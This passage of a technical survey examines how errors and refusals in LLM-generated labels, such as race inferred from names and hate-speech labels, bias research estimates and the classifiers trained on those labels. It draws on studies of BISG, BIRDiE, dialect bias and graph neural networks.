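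Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters, so coverage was not lower for every minority group. Surnames often fail to distinguish Black from White Americans, and WRU labelled 82% of Black voters as White when it had only their surnames. Haiku correctly identified 67.2% of the Black voters it labelled, or 16.8% of all Black voters in the sample. Counting its labels would give a Black share of 9.7% for the sample, when the true share was 25%.

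Ordinary classifiers can also widen gaps between groups when they skip uncertain cases. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On one, where the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the classifier answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test on photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell, because the classifier was confidently wrong about many of its members and skipping removed only the uncertain answers. Under-represented groups may also lose more labels, since classifiers are often more uncertain about them, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out.

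### Wrong labels and missing labels

Pipal and colleagues then used each tool's labels to estimate two differences between White and Black voters. Among voters with the relevant records, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. White voters were also 4.3 years older on average. Because the true answers were known, the researchers could split the error in each estimate exactly:

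- Misclassification = the gap according to the tool's labels, minus the true gap among the voters it labelled.
- Selection = the true gap among the voters it labelled, minus the true gap among all voters.

The total bias is the sum of selection bias and misclassification bias. A tool that labels everyone has no selection bias, but it can still misclassify many people.

Misclassification usually shrinks a gap because it mixes the groups. Suppose a fifth of the voters labelled Black are really White, a fifth of those labelled White are really Black, and the errors are unrelated to party. The Democratic share would then be 62.7% among voters labelled Black and 31.0% among those labelled White, a gap of 31.7 points instead of the true 52.9. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show more generally that, for two groups in one area, the estimated gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 −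 *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the two labelled groups.

Every tool in the voter study understated the registration gap when Pipal and colleagues used hard labels, treating each voter's most likely category as the truth. The estimates were too small by 36% for Haiku to 65% for Qwen. Haiku did best because few of the labels it gave were wrong. Its estimate was still 19 points too small, and about 15 of those points came from misclassification.

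By contrast, Haiku's labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters, giving 10.3 years instead of 4.3. Voters it labelled White averaged 52.6 years and those it labelled Black averaged 42.3. Selection accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Those it refused outright to label were slightly younger than average, at 47.5, but this only partly offset the effect, so the Black voters who remained were unusually young.

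Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger Black voters, which would make those voters easier for the model to label, but they can't confirm this with their data. Haiku left 75% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters unlabelled, but comparing these rates would not have revealed the problem because they don't measure age. Weighting the labelled voters to restore the correct racial balance would not have helped either, since the Black voters in the data would still have been disproportionately young.

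### Filling the gaps with a second tool

One fix is to keep Haiku's labels and use pyethnicity for the people Haiku declined to label. This restored full coverage, removed the selection bias, and reduced the error in the age gap from 6.0 years to about 0.1.

That result was partly luck. Pipal and colleagues calculated the average ages expected if labelling errors were unrelated to age within each racial group. On those figures, misclassification would have shrunk the gap to about 1.4 years. But the combined labels also tended to put younger Black voters in the Black group and miss older ones, which widened the gap back to nearly its true size. These errors may not cancel in another dataset.

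Using pyethnicity to label the voters Haiku had skipped made the estimate of the registration gap worse. The combined labels understated the gap by 26 points, compared with 19 for Haiku's labels alone, because pyethnicity was less accurate on those voters. It was right for 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled but only 66.6% of the rest. The combined labels were 78.1% accurate overall, no better than pyethnicity's 78.5% alone. Mostly the same names were difficult for both tools, so neither could do much to make up for the other's weaknesses.

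### How BIRDiE estimates a gap without labelling anyone

Researchers can sometimes estimate a difference between groups without labelling each person. The standard American method for inferring race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. It combines how common the person's surname is in each group with the racial make-up of the area where they live. For example, a voter might have a 60% probability of being Black and a 40% probability of being White.

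Probabilities don't solve the problem on their own. Researchers often use them as weights, so a voter with a 60% chance of being Black and a 40% chance of being White counts as 0.6 of a Black voter and 0.4 of a White one. In the North Carolina data, this weighting understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%, generally more than hard labels did. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better way to use the probabilities, called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE).

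An invented county shows the idea. It has equal numbers of voters with surnames X and Y, all of them Black or White. BISG gives a 90% probability of being Black for surname X and 30% for surname Y. Of the voters named X, 65% are Democrats, compared with 35% of those named Y. If *b* and *w* are the Democratic percentages among Black and White voters, then

0.9*b* + 0.1*w* = 65

0.3*b* + 0.7*w* = 35

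The solution is *b* = 70 and *w* = 20, a gap of 50 points. With hard labels, every X would count as Black and every Y as White, and the gap would be 30 points. Weighting would give about 19. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so BIRDiE estimates the rates that best fit all of them. It alternates between calculating the rates and using each person's outcome to update their race probabilities.

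The equations work only if surname is unrelated to party among people of the same race who live in the same area. White voters named Smith, for example, must be as likely to be Democrats as White voters named Thomas in the same area. The assumption fails if people are treated differently because of their surnames. It can also fail when a racial category is broad. McCartan and colleagues note that an Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general.

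BIRDiE did well in both North Carolina tests. In the original test, it estimated a registration gap of 48.5 points and weighting estimated 24.1, while the true gap was 54.6. In the other test, Pipal and colleagues used BISG probabilities based on surname and county and estimated a gap of 54.1 points, while the true gap was 52.9. Their two other main versions were within three points. But when they let party rates vary by county and based the probabilities on surnames alone, the estimate was up to 12 points off. They recommend trying several versions because wide disagreement between them is a warning sign. Both tests cover only one state, and the age estimates were less certain.

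BIRDiE works without an LLM, and adding one did not clearly improve it. When Pipal and colleagues combined LLM answers with BISG, accuracy on individual voters rose from 74.1% to as much as 79.4%, the best in their study. But BIRDiE's estimate of the registration gap was off by 3.4 to 5.4 points with the LLM answers and by 2.0 points without them. One problem is that the LLM and BISG both use the surname, so combining them counts the same evidence twice and produces overconfident predictions.

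Chasalow and colleagues used an LLM in a more promising way, to list typical names for each group. They then turned the lists into probabilities using data on where people with similar names live. Feeding these probabilities into BIRDiE gave nearly the same estimates as standard BISG. The method doesn't need a government table of names by race, which most countries lack.

### Evidence in favour of LLMs

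Earlier benchmarks found that LLMs' errors were less concentrated among non-White names than surname dictionaries' errors were. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) tested 12 LLMs on the names of 100,000 Florida voters, and most of the models labelled race correctly 75% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o correctly labelled 74% of Asian voters, compared with 56% for the best older model trained on voter records. But it correctly labelled 55% of Black voters, compared with 68% for that older model.

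Newer models seem to have improved on Black voters' names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that Gemini 3 Flash identified 80.0% of Black voters in a North Carolina sample, compared with 53.1% for BISG. Gemini saw full names while BISG used only surnames, but Gemini was still more accurate overall when given just the surname and county. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest. Gemini's showed no statistically significant rise, though the result was borderline (*p* = 0.06). This is an advantage for Gemini because errors that vary with income can distort any study of race and wealth.

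Dasanaike typically prompted the model to return one of the listed categories and did not offer "Unknown". That may reduce selection in who gets labelled, but forcing a weaker model to answer can replace missing labels with wrong ones. In a trial on 200 voters, Pipal and colleagues raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82% by telling it that the labels were for aggregate research, but accuracy among labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. Assuming Haiku kept its original answers, only about a third of the extra labels were right. A small change in wording can also reduce coverage, as when asking for "ethnic or cultural background" left 99% of the voters unlabelled.

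Missing labels are usually less common when LLMs classify text than when they classify people. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, GPT-4o failed to give a valid category for 0.1% of items in a test of implicit hate speech, though the small Llama-3.2-3B failed on 24%. The risk may be higher for posts that mention social groups. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked LLMs to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, refusals were most common in the dataset with the most group names. One model, Mixtral, refused 32.5% of requests in that dataset and 3.7% in another. These rates may not apply to labelling, which is a different task from rewriting.

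A small share of missing labels can matter when the difference between groups is also small. Törnberg's dialect experiment lost 5% of its planned labels. If all the missing labels were for AAE texts and spread evenly across the questions, about a tenth of the AAE labels would be missing. That could not explain the 77-point gap in professional tone, but it could noticeably change the 9-point gap in toxicity.

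## How concentrated label errors pass into a trained model

Wrong or missing labels bias a researcher's estimates directly. If the labels are also used as training data, a student model may repeat the errors on millions of new texts. The student does not learn every error, however. It can be more accurate overall than the labels it learned from and still perform worse for one group than the annotator model did.

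### Random and repeated errors

Training adjusts a student model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible on average. If 80% of posts of a certain kind are labeled "harmless", the best fit gives each one an 80% probability of being harmless. Software that picks the most likely category will then label all of them harmless. With unlimited data, a student therefore learns the most common label for each kind of text.

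Random errors mostly disappear in this process. Suppose an annotator model labels 1,000 similar harmless posts and wrongly flags a fifth of them at random. The most common label is still "harmless", so the student gets all 1,000 right. With only five such posts, there is a 6% chance that most of the labels are wrong, but with 25 the chance falls to about 1 in 2,700.

Now suppose the posts all contain a word that the annotator model treats as an insult, and it flags 90% of them. The most common label is wrong, and more examples only make the student more confident in it. The student applies the mistake more consistently than the annotator model did, because it flags the other 10% too. LLM errors will often follow this pattern, since the same model with the same prompt tends to treat similar wording alike. In Törnberg's audit, for example, all 19 models marked down AAE introductions for professional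 tone.

You can't tell from an annotator's accuracy what kind of errors it makes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a study that compares a treated group with an untreated one. One annotator flips 15% of its labels at random and is 85.0% accurate. Another is 93.8% accurate, but it misses 3% of the real positives in the treated group and 30% in the untreated group. If the treatment had no effect and half of each group were really positive, the random annotator would label about 50% of each group positive. The more accurate one, which most researchers would choose, would label 48.5% of the treated group and 35% of the untreated group positive, even if it made no other mistakes. The simulation also includes an annotator with the opposite bias and 93.6% accuracy, so two annotators with almost the same accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions.

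Real student models have limited examples of each kind of text, and a large network that trains for too long can memorise individual wrong labels. The ideal case of unlimited data still helps predict which errors more data will remove.

### How a student learns to flag group B

In the 10,000-post example, the LLM wrongly flags 180 of group B's 900 harmless posts. The effect on a student model trained on these labels depends on which posts those are.

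Say the errors gather around a phrase that is common in B's dialect. It occurs in 200 of B's harmless posts and 20 of its hateful ones, and the LLM flags 90% of each. That accounts for all 180 false flags. The student's training data then contain 220 posts with the phrase, of which 198 have the label "hateful", so the student learns that the phrase signals hate. Suppose also that the LLM's other mistakes are random, including its 324 false flags on group A's posts and the 100 hateful posts it missed. With enough data, the student learns to correct those. On new posts in the same proportions, the results would be:

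| | LLM's labels | Student's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Group A's false positive rate | 4% | 0% |
| Group B's false positive rate | 20% | 22% |

The student's overall accuracy has risen by four points, but all of the gain is on group A's posts and the hateful posts. Accuracy on group B's harmless posts has fallen slightly.

The errors may instead be scattered across B's harmless posts, with nothing in common except B's general style of writing. "Harmless" is then still the most common label for those posts, and the damage is subtler. The LLM labels 27.0% of B's posts as hateful and 12.6% of A's, so the odds of that label are about 2.6 times as high for a post in B's style. A student model that uses style as one feature among others will score every post in B's style as more likely to be hateful. A borderline post that scores 30% in A's style would score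 about 52% in B's, just enough to be flagged. Obviously friendly posts would still be classified as harmless, so a quick look at a few examples might not reveal the problem.

Existing toxicity classifiers seem to have learned shortcuts of this sort. Kath and colleagues cite work in which such classifiers often flagged harmless statements that mentioned minority groups and missed implied hate. A classifier would make both errors if it had learned to associate certain words with hate and relied less on the sentence's meaning.

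### Annotator error and estimation error

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the argument as a formula. For any text, let *P* be the true probability of each category, *P*ₛ the probability that the annotator model assigns each label, and *P̂* the student's prediction. Lu and Smith measure the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

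KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the categories *y*. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* match, and it grows when *Q* gives a low probability to something that *P* makes likely. The student's expected error is then roughly the sum of two parts:

E[KL(*P* ‖ *P̂*)] ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + E[KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)]

E stands for the average over random draws of the training set. The first part is the annotator error, the distance between the truth and the annotator model's labels. The second is the estimation error, the distance between those labels and what the student learns from a limited sample of them. More labels from the same annotator model reduce the estimation error but not the annotator error.

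The first part, annotator error, can differ greatly between groups. Suppose a student could judge posts only by whether they were in A's style or B's. In both groups, 10% of posts are actually hateful, but the LLM labels 12.6% of A's posts and 27% of B's as hateful. The annotator error is then 0.003 for A and 0.089 for B, about 27 times as much. Another million labels from the same LLM would not change either figure.

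The formula is only approximate. An exact version has a third part:

Σ [*P*(*y*) − *P*ₛ(*y*)] log [*P*ₛ(*y*) / *P̂*(*y*)]

The term that the approximation leaves out is the product of the annotator's error and the student's. It disappears as the student comes to match the annotator model, so the conclusion about unlimited data holds. Lu and Smith also argue that annotator error magnifies estimation error, making students less stable from one training run to the next. That doesn't follow from their two-part formula, which only adds the parts together. Any such effect would have to come from the omitted term. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of how annotator error affects the variance of the results.

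### When the class is rare

Label precision falls as a class becomes rarer, so most of a student's examples of a rare class may be wrong. An annotator model with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% has a label precision of 95% for a class that makes up half the data, but only 28% for a class that makes up 2%. In 10,000 items, the model correctly labels 190 of the 200 real positives in the rarer class but also labels 490 of the 9,800 negatives as positive, so 490 of the student's 680 examples of the class would be mislabeled.

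A student model can still learn the right distinction if the 490 errors are random, because any given kind of negative item has the right label 95% of the time, but not if the errors resemble one another. For example, an annotator model searching medical notes for a rare inherited disease might flag notes that mention only a relative's diagnosis. The student would then learn to detect family history as well as the disease, and most of the patients it flagged could be healthy relatives of people who have it.

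Developers often give extra weight to items with the rare label so that both labels count equally in training. This works well when the labels are correct, but it also gives extra weight to every false positive, so even random errors can become a problem. In this example, each positive label would count 13.7 times, which would raise the weighted share of wrong labels among the real negatives from 5% to 42%. For any kind of negative text that the annotator model wrongly flags 7% of the time, wrong labels would make up more than half of the weighted total, and the student would learn to flag all of it.

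Annotator models can also miss most of a rare class. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm. Each model labelled its own portion of the data and a shared set. The researchers told the models to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic, and to use "Neutral" or "Other" for unclear sentiments and topics. The models relied heavily on these fallback answers. They labelled 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a human-calibrated reference, and missed about three-quarters of the sarcastic ones.

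The four models appeared to agree because they nearly always answered "No". Their agreement on which comments were sarcastic was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of about −0.001). A researcher who took agreement between models as a sign of quality would have accepted these labels. Pramanik and colleagues found that the bias carried over to more than 40 models trained on the data, whatever their architecture.

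Training can make such misses worse. If an annotator model misses four-fifths of hateful comments and the misses are spread evenly, even the most typical hateful comments are labeled "No" four times out of five. A student model that picks the most likely label will then never flag a comment as hateful. In the Bengali data, it would still match about 98% of the annotator models' labels and about 91% of the human reference labels.

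Annotator models may have come to underuse some labels in the same way. Kath and colleagues report that the older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, used "abusive" too rarely, probably because most of the examples in their training data were negative. When such a model labels training data for another model, the new data can also contain too few positive examples.

### Results on four datasets

Lu and Smith tested what happens in practice when small classifiers learn from LLM labels. Their annotator models were two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The prompt described the categories and gave three worked examples. The student was RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They trained it on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets and repeated each experiment five times:

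- IMDB: film reviews, half positive and half negative.
- Ecommerce: product listings in four fairly balanced categories.
- Manifestos: sentences from party manifestos about the past, present or future, with unequal class sizes.
- Toxic: tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with very unequal class sizes.

The table gives accuracy, then macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class with 50 texts counts as much in macro-F1 as a class with 5,000, so failures on rare classes lower it noticeably. The last two columns show attempts to improve the labels from the 7-billion-parameter model.

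| Dataset | Human labels | Qwen 3B labels | Qwen 7B labels | 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 7B, changing labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.5 / 83.5 |
| Ecommerce | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 | 91.8 / 91.9 | 95.1 / 95.2 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 | 71.1 / 62.5 | 81.6 / 78.0 |
| Toxic | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 | 81.6 / 61.4 | 89.2 / 74.1 |

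(The 83.5 for IMDB is almost certainly a misprint for 93.5, since the two measures should nearly coincide when the classes are equal in size.)

Training on LLM labels lowered the student's score by less than one point on film reviews. The loss was larger on the unbalanced datasets, and accuracy understated it. With labels from the 7B model, accuracy on Toxic fell by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. About 77% of the tweets in the original dataset are "offensive" and 6% are "hate speech", so a classifier that labelled every tweet "offensive" would have an accuracy of about 77% but a macro-F1 of only 29%. The student's accuracy was 83.9%, not far above that baseline.

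Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the annotator model and the student did consistently worse on the smaller classes. This fits the theory, but they don't give error rates for each class, and the averages don't show how closely the student's mistakes matched the annotator model's. The Ecommerce classes were nearly balanced, so the 30-point drop there with labels from the 3B model must have another explanation, probably that the 3B model was bad at the task.

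A larger annotator model did not always produce better students. On Toxic, students trained on 7B labels did worse by both measures than those trained on 3B labels. These models are small and were released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the best current LLMs would be, and Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as models improve. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 is likely to remain a useful warning sign because it depends on class sizes, not on the model.

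Students trained on LLM labels also stopped improving sooner as Lu and Smith added training data, which is expected if annotator errors limit how accurate a student can become. Their predictions varied more between training runs, too. On Manifestos, all five runs gave the same label to 82% of test texts when the student learned from human labels, compared with 50% for 3B labels and 30% for 7B labels. On Toxic, the figures were 88%, 47% and 77%, so the larger annotator model reduced the instability there. A platform's decision to remove someone's post may therefore depend partly on the random settings of one training run.

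### Replacing the doubtful labels

Lu and Smith tried to find the bad labels and replace them with human ones. Their first method used entropy, a measure of how evenly an LLM spreads its probability over the possible labels. They ranked the texts by entropy and assigned the correct labels to those at the top, where the LLM was least certain.

Replacing uncertain labels helped surprisingly little. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the four datasets, probably by chance, and macro-F1 recovered only about 10% of its loss on Manifestos and 26% on Toxic. An LLM is often confident when it repeats a mistake, so this method tends to leave repeated mistakes in the training data, and those are the ones a student model learns most readily.

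The second method, a consistency ensemble, worked much better. Lu and Smith prompted the LLM several times with different worked examples and used a human label wherever its answer changed. This recovered more than 90% of the lost macro-F1 on both Manifestos and Toxic. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 60–75% for the two methods together, but their results table supports the higher figure for the ensemble. The method also restored consistency between runs almost completely on Manifestos, though not on Toxic.

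It is hard to tell how much of this success came from choosing the right labels to replace, because Lu and Smith don't report how many answers changed. The ensemble may have used far more human labels than the entropy method. It also requires several LLM calls for every text. If an LLM mislabels a dialect in the same way whatever examples the prompt contains, its answer never changes and the error stays. Voting among several different LLMs has a similar weakness, because it helps less when nearly all the models are biased in the same direction, as they were in Törnberg's dialect tests. It helps more when their biases differ, as with the media-bias annotators that Kath and colleagues describe, which had distinct political leanings.

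### Classifiers that flag African American English

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced dialect bias from LLM labels into classifiers trained on them. They had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on each dataset's labels. When run on tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE), the classifiers put AAE tweets in classes such as "hate", "offensive" and "racism" more often than SAE tweets. They also had a higher false positive rate on AAE, meaning they mislabeled harmless AAE tweets more often, so the gap may not come only from differences in what people wrote.

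Classifiers trained on human labels have the same fault, so the result doesn't show that LLM labels are worse than human ones. *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms* (Okpala, 2024) describes it in models trained on existing offensive-language datasets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. When the comparison included only tweets with particular keywords, the gap narrowed in most cases but didn't close, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of it.

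The most detailed figures for human labels come from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which used two datasets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One, which Lu and Smith call Toxic, has about 25,000 tweets, and the other has about 100,000. A statistical model estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE) from its words, using language patterns linked to census data. The estimated probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Toxic dataset and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

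Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets left out of training, treating the crowd workers' labels as correct.

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | False positive rate, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Toxic | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger dataset | False positive rate, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger dataset | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

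The crowd workers had not labelled the false positives offensive or abusive, so the classifiers did more than reproduce the labels they were trained on. The theory predicts this for a student model that has learned a general rule linking AAE with offence. The classifier trained on Toxic was nevertheless more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English. This can happen despite a high false positive rate if most of the AAE tweets in the test data are labelled "offensive", because few tweets are then left that could be false positives.

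The rule could come from the way the tweets were collected as well as from biased judgement by the crowd workers. The researchers who built the Toxic dataset searched Twitter for words from a list of hate-speech terms. Some of those words are slurs when outsiders use them but ordinary among AAE speakers, so the search could have collected an unrepresentative sample of AAE. A student might then link the dialect with offence even if every label were right. A student trained on LLM labels for the same tweets could learn the same link, and so could some students in Okpala and Cheng's study if their datasets were collected in a similar way.

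The rule also carried over when Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets outside the training data. The classifier trained on Toxic gave tweets in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for tweets in White-aligned English. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. This gap is probably smaller because many African Americans don't write in AAE on Twitter, or do so only sometimes. These comparisons assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues say they did not test.

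### Telling the annotator about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in human labels. They asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five workers judged each tweet in each version of the task. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" when asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone.

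| What the workers saw | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% |
| The tweet and a prompt about the author's likely race | 30.1% |

When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no independent standard of offensiveness, so fewer "yes" answers do not necessarily mean more accurate labels. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much the change would affect a model trained on them.

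Naming the dialect makes human annotators fairer, but when Okpala and Cheng added it to the prompt, LLMs put more AAE tweets in the negative classes. A person who learns that a tweet is in AAE may realise that a word has a friendlier meaning there, while an LLM may connect the dialect's name with stereotypes in its training text. Consistent with this, Bui and colleagues found that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. Neither study establishes the cause, and newer models may respond differently from GPT-4 and Llama-3. Still, an instruction that makes people fairer needs testing before it goes into an LLM prompt.

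### Models that learn from their own labels

Before LLMs became common annotators, developers who could afford only a few human labels often let a model label the rest of its own training data. In this form of semi-supervised learning, the model first learns from the human labels, then assigns "pseudo-labels" to the unlabelled items and learns from those too. This method usually raises average accuracy, but *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) found that the gains were uneven.

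In one test on small photographs, a model trained with 25 human labels for each of ten classes recognised cars well from the start and improved, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the classes, including dogs, had only 12 human labels each, its accuracy on dogs fell during training. The model's pseudo-labels are mostly correct for classes it already recognises well, so training on them improves its accuracy further. For classes it recognises poorly, many pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on them increases its confidence in wrong predictions.

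Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the final model's error for a simplified case, in which one model labels the data once and a second model learns from the result. The limit is the sum of the share of wrong labels in the combined data, the uncertainty within the pseudo-labels, and a third term, which is the only one that shrinks as the number of items grows. This matches Lu and Smith's division between annotator error and estimation error, and it applies to each group separately.

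To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues define a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − starting accuracy) / (accuracy if every item had a human label − starting accuracy)

If a group starts at 60%, reaches 75% with pseudo-labels and would reach 80% with full human labels, its benefit ratio is 0.75. A negative ratio means the pseudo-labels made the model worse for that group.

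Their limits on error also give a rough prediction of this ratio. It is 1 − *η*/Δ, where *η* is the share of wrong labels for the group and Δ is the reduction in the error limit from having more items, all correctly labelled. For a group of 10,000 items, of which 400 have human labels, Δ is about 0.118 at a 95% confidence level. The predicted ratio is then 0.58 if 5% of the group's labels are wrong and −0.69 if 20% are wrong. These error rates are close to those of groups A and B in the 10,000-post example. The break-even point here is about 12% wrong labels, but it comes from comparing worst-case limits and shouldn't be used as a practical threshold.

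Zhu and colleagues tested three methods of semi-supervised learning on images and text. Classes with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, and some classes with low starting accuracy gained almost nothing. The test closest to hate-speech labelling used online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, grouped by the people each comment mentions, not by who wrote it. Each cell gives the benefit ratio in percent for toxic comments, then for harmless ones.

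| Group mentioned | 400 human labels, unbalanced | 400 human labels, balanced | 800 human labels, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24.7 / 27.3 | 28.6 / 15.4 | 13.0 / 3.9 |
| Black | 21.8 / −8.3 | 0.0 / 14.3 | 25.0 / 10.7 |
| Latino | 28.2 / −13.8 | 11.1 / 6.9 | 7.7 / 16.7 |
| White | −9.6 / 29.5 | 40.6 / −7.4 | 24.0 / 20.0 |

In the unbalanced data, the model became better at recognising toxic comments about Black and Latino people and worse at recognising harmless ones. The reverse happened for comments about White people. This pattern would appear if the model treated a mention of Black or Latino people as a sign of toxicity and a mention of White people as a sign of harmlessness, as the student in the 10,000-post example treats B's phrase as a sign of hate.

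Balancing the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data reduced the number of negative ratios from three to one. Doubling the human labels as well removed the last one. The average ratio rose slightly, from 12% to 15%, so the more even result didn't reduce the overall gain. The individual figures are unreliable, though, because many are simple fractions such as 1/7 and 1/13, which probably means that they depend on a few test comments.

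An LLM annotator differs from these models because its starting accuracy for a group comes mainly from its original training, not from a few hundred human labels in the project. Balancing the student's data would therefore only change how much weight the student gives to labels that are already wrong, without making the LLM better at reading AAE or Wolof.

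## Label errors that cluster in parts of a network

The 10,000-post example treats every post separately, but many datasets also record links between items, such as citations between papers, hyperlinks between web pages or friendships between people. A classifier that uses these links can be more accurate, but a wrong label on one item can then affect predictions for the items around it.

### How a graph neural network classifies an item

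Researchers call a dataset with links a graph. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies an item from its own features, such as the words in a paper's abstract, and the features of its neighbours, the items it has links with. In a simple version, each layer of the network calculates

new features of an item = *f*(*W* × average features of the item and its neighbours)

where *W* is a table of numbers that the network learns in training and *f* is a fixed function. After one layer, an item's features reflect its neighbours. After two, they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. The last layer gives a probability for each class.

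Averaging helps when linked items tend to share a class, a property known as homophily. Database papers mostly cite other database papers, so the neighbours of a paper with a vague abstract provide useful evidence about it. On some graphs, linked items often belong to different classes. A professor's web page, for example, may be linked mainly with course pages. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Links Mislead*, found that on four university websites, moving each page's prediction towards its neighbours' classes lowered accuracy by at least nine points. The same step improved accuracy on all seven of their other graphs, which included citation networks and online shops.

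### An item with five labelled neighbours

A GNN averages the features of neighbouring items and uses labels only as training targets. Neighbouring items have similar averaged features, so a GNN that learns the wrong class for one item will tend to predict that class for nearby items too. A vote among labelled neighbours roughly imitates this effect.

If a database paper has five labelled neighbours that are all database papers, but the LLM has labelled three of them "data mining", a vote among the neighbours goes three to two for the wrong class. If the LLM had given those three papers three different wrong labels, "database" would have won with two votes.

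Suppose 20 such papers each have five neighbours of their own, and 12 of the 100 neighbour labels are wrong. The labels are 88% accurate wherever the errors fall. If four papers each have three neighbours mislabelled with the same wrong class, the vote misclassifies those four papers. If 12 papers each have one mislabelled neighbour, it misclassifies none. If the errors fall at random, each paper has only about a 1% chance of having three or more mislabelled neighbours.

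Real GNNs show a similar effect. In *NoisyGL*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) randomly changed 30% of the training labels in Cora, a small citation network. The GNN correctly classified 80.8% of unlabelled papers next to a correctly labelled one, but only 51.6% of those next to a mislabelled one. The figure was 72.0% for papers with no labelled neighbour, so a wrong label nearby was worse than none. The gap was much smaller (92.2% and 87.0%) in a network of Amazon products, where items have about 31 links each, compared with four in Cora, and so depend less on any one neighbour.

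LLM labeling errors usually reduce a graph neural network's (GNN's) accuracy more than random errors do. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* compared GPT-4o Mini's labels for ten graphs with labels that had the same share of random errors, and the LLM's errors lowered accuracy more on nine of the ten. In a network of history books, about 32% of the labels were wrong. For example, the LLM put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". The GNN's accuracy on this network was 83.2% with correct labels, 82.4% with random errors and 66.5% with the LLM's errors.

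The links were probably not the main cause of that loss, because a classifier that ignored them scored about the same on the LLM's labels (65.7%). Repeated errors are harmful even without links, as the previous section explained.

### Where the LLM's errors gather

In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined which parts of a graph an LLM labels badly. They used three citation networks (Citeseer, Cora and PubMed), a network of Wikipedia articles (WikiCS) and one of computer-science publications (DBLP). In each, between 66% and 81% of links join items of the same class.

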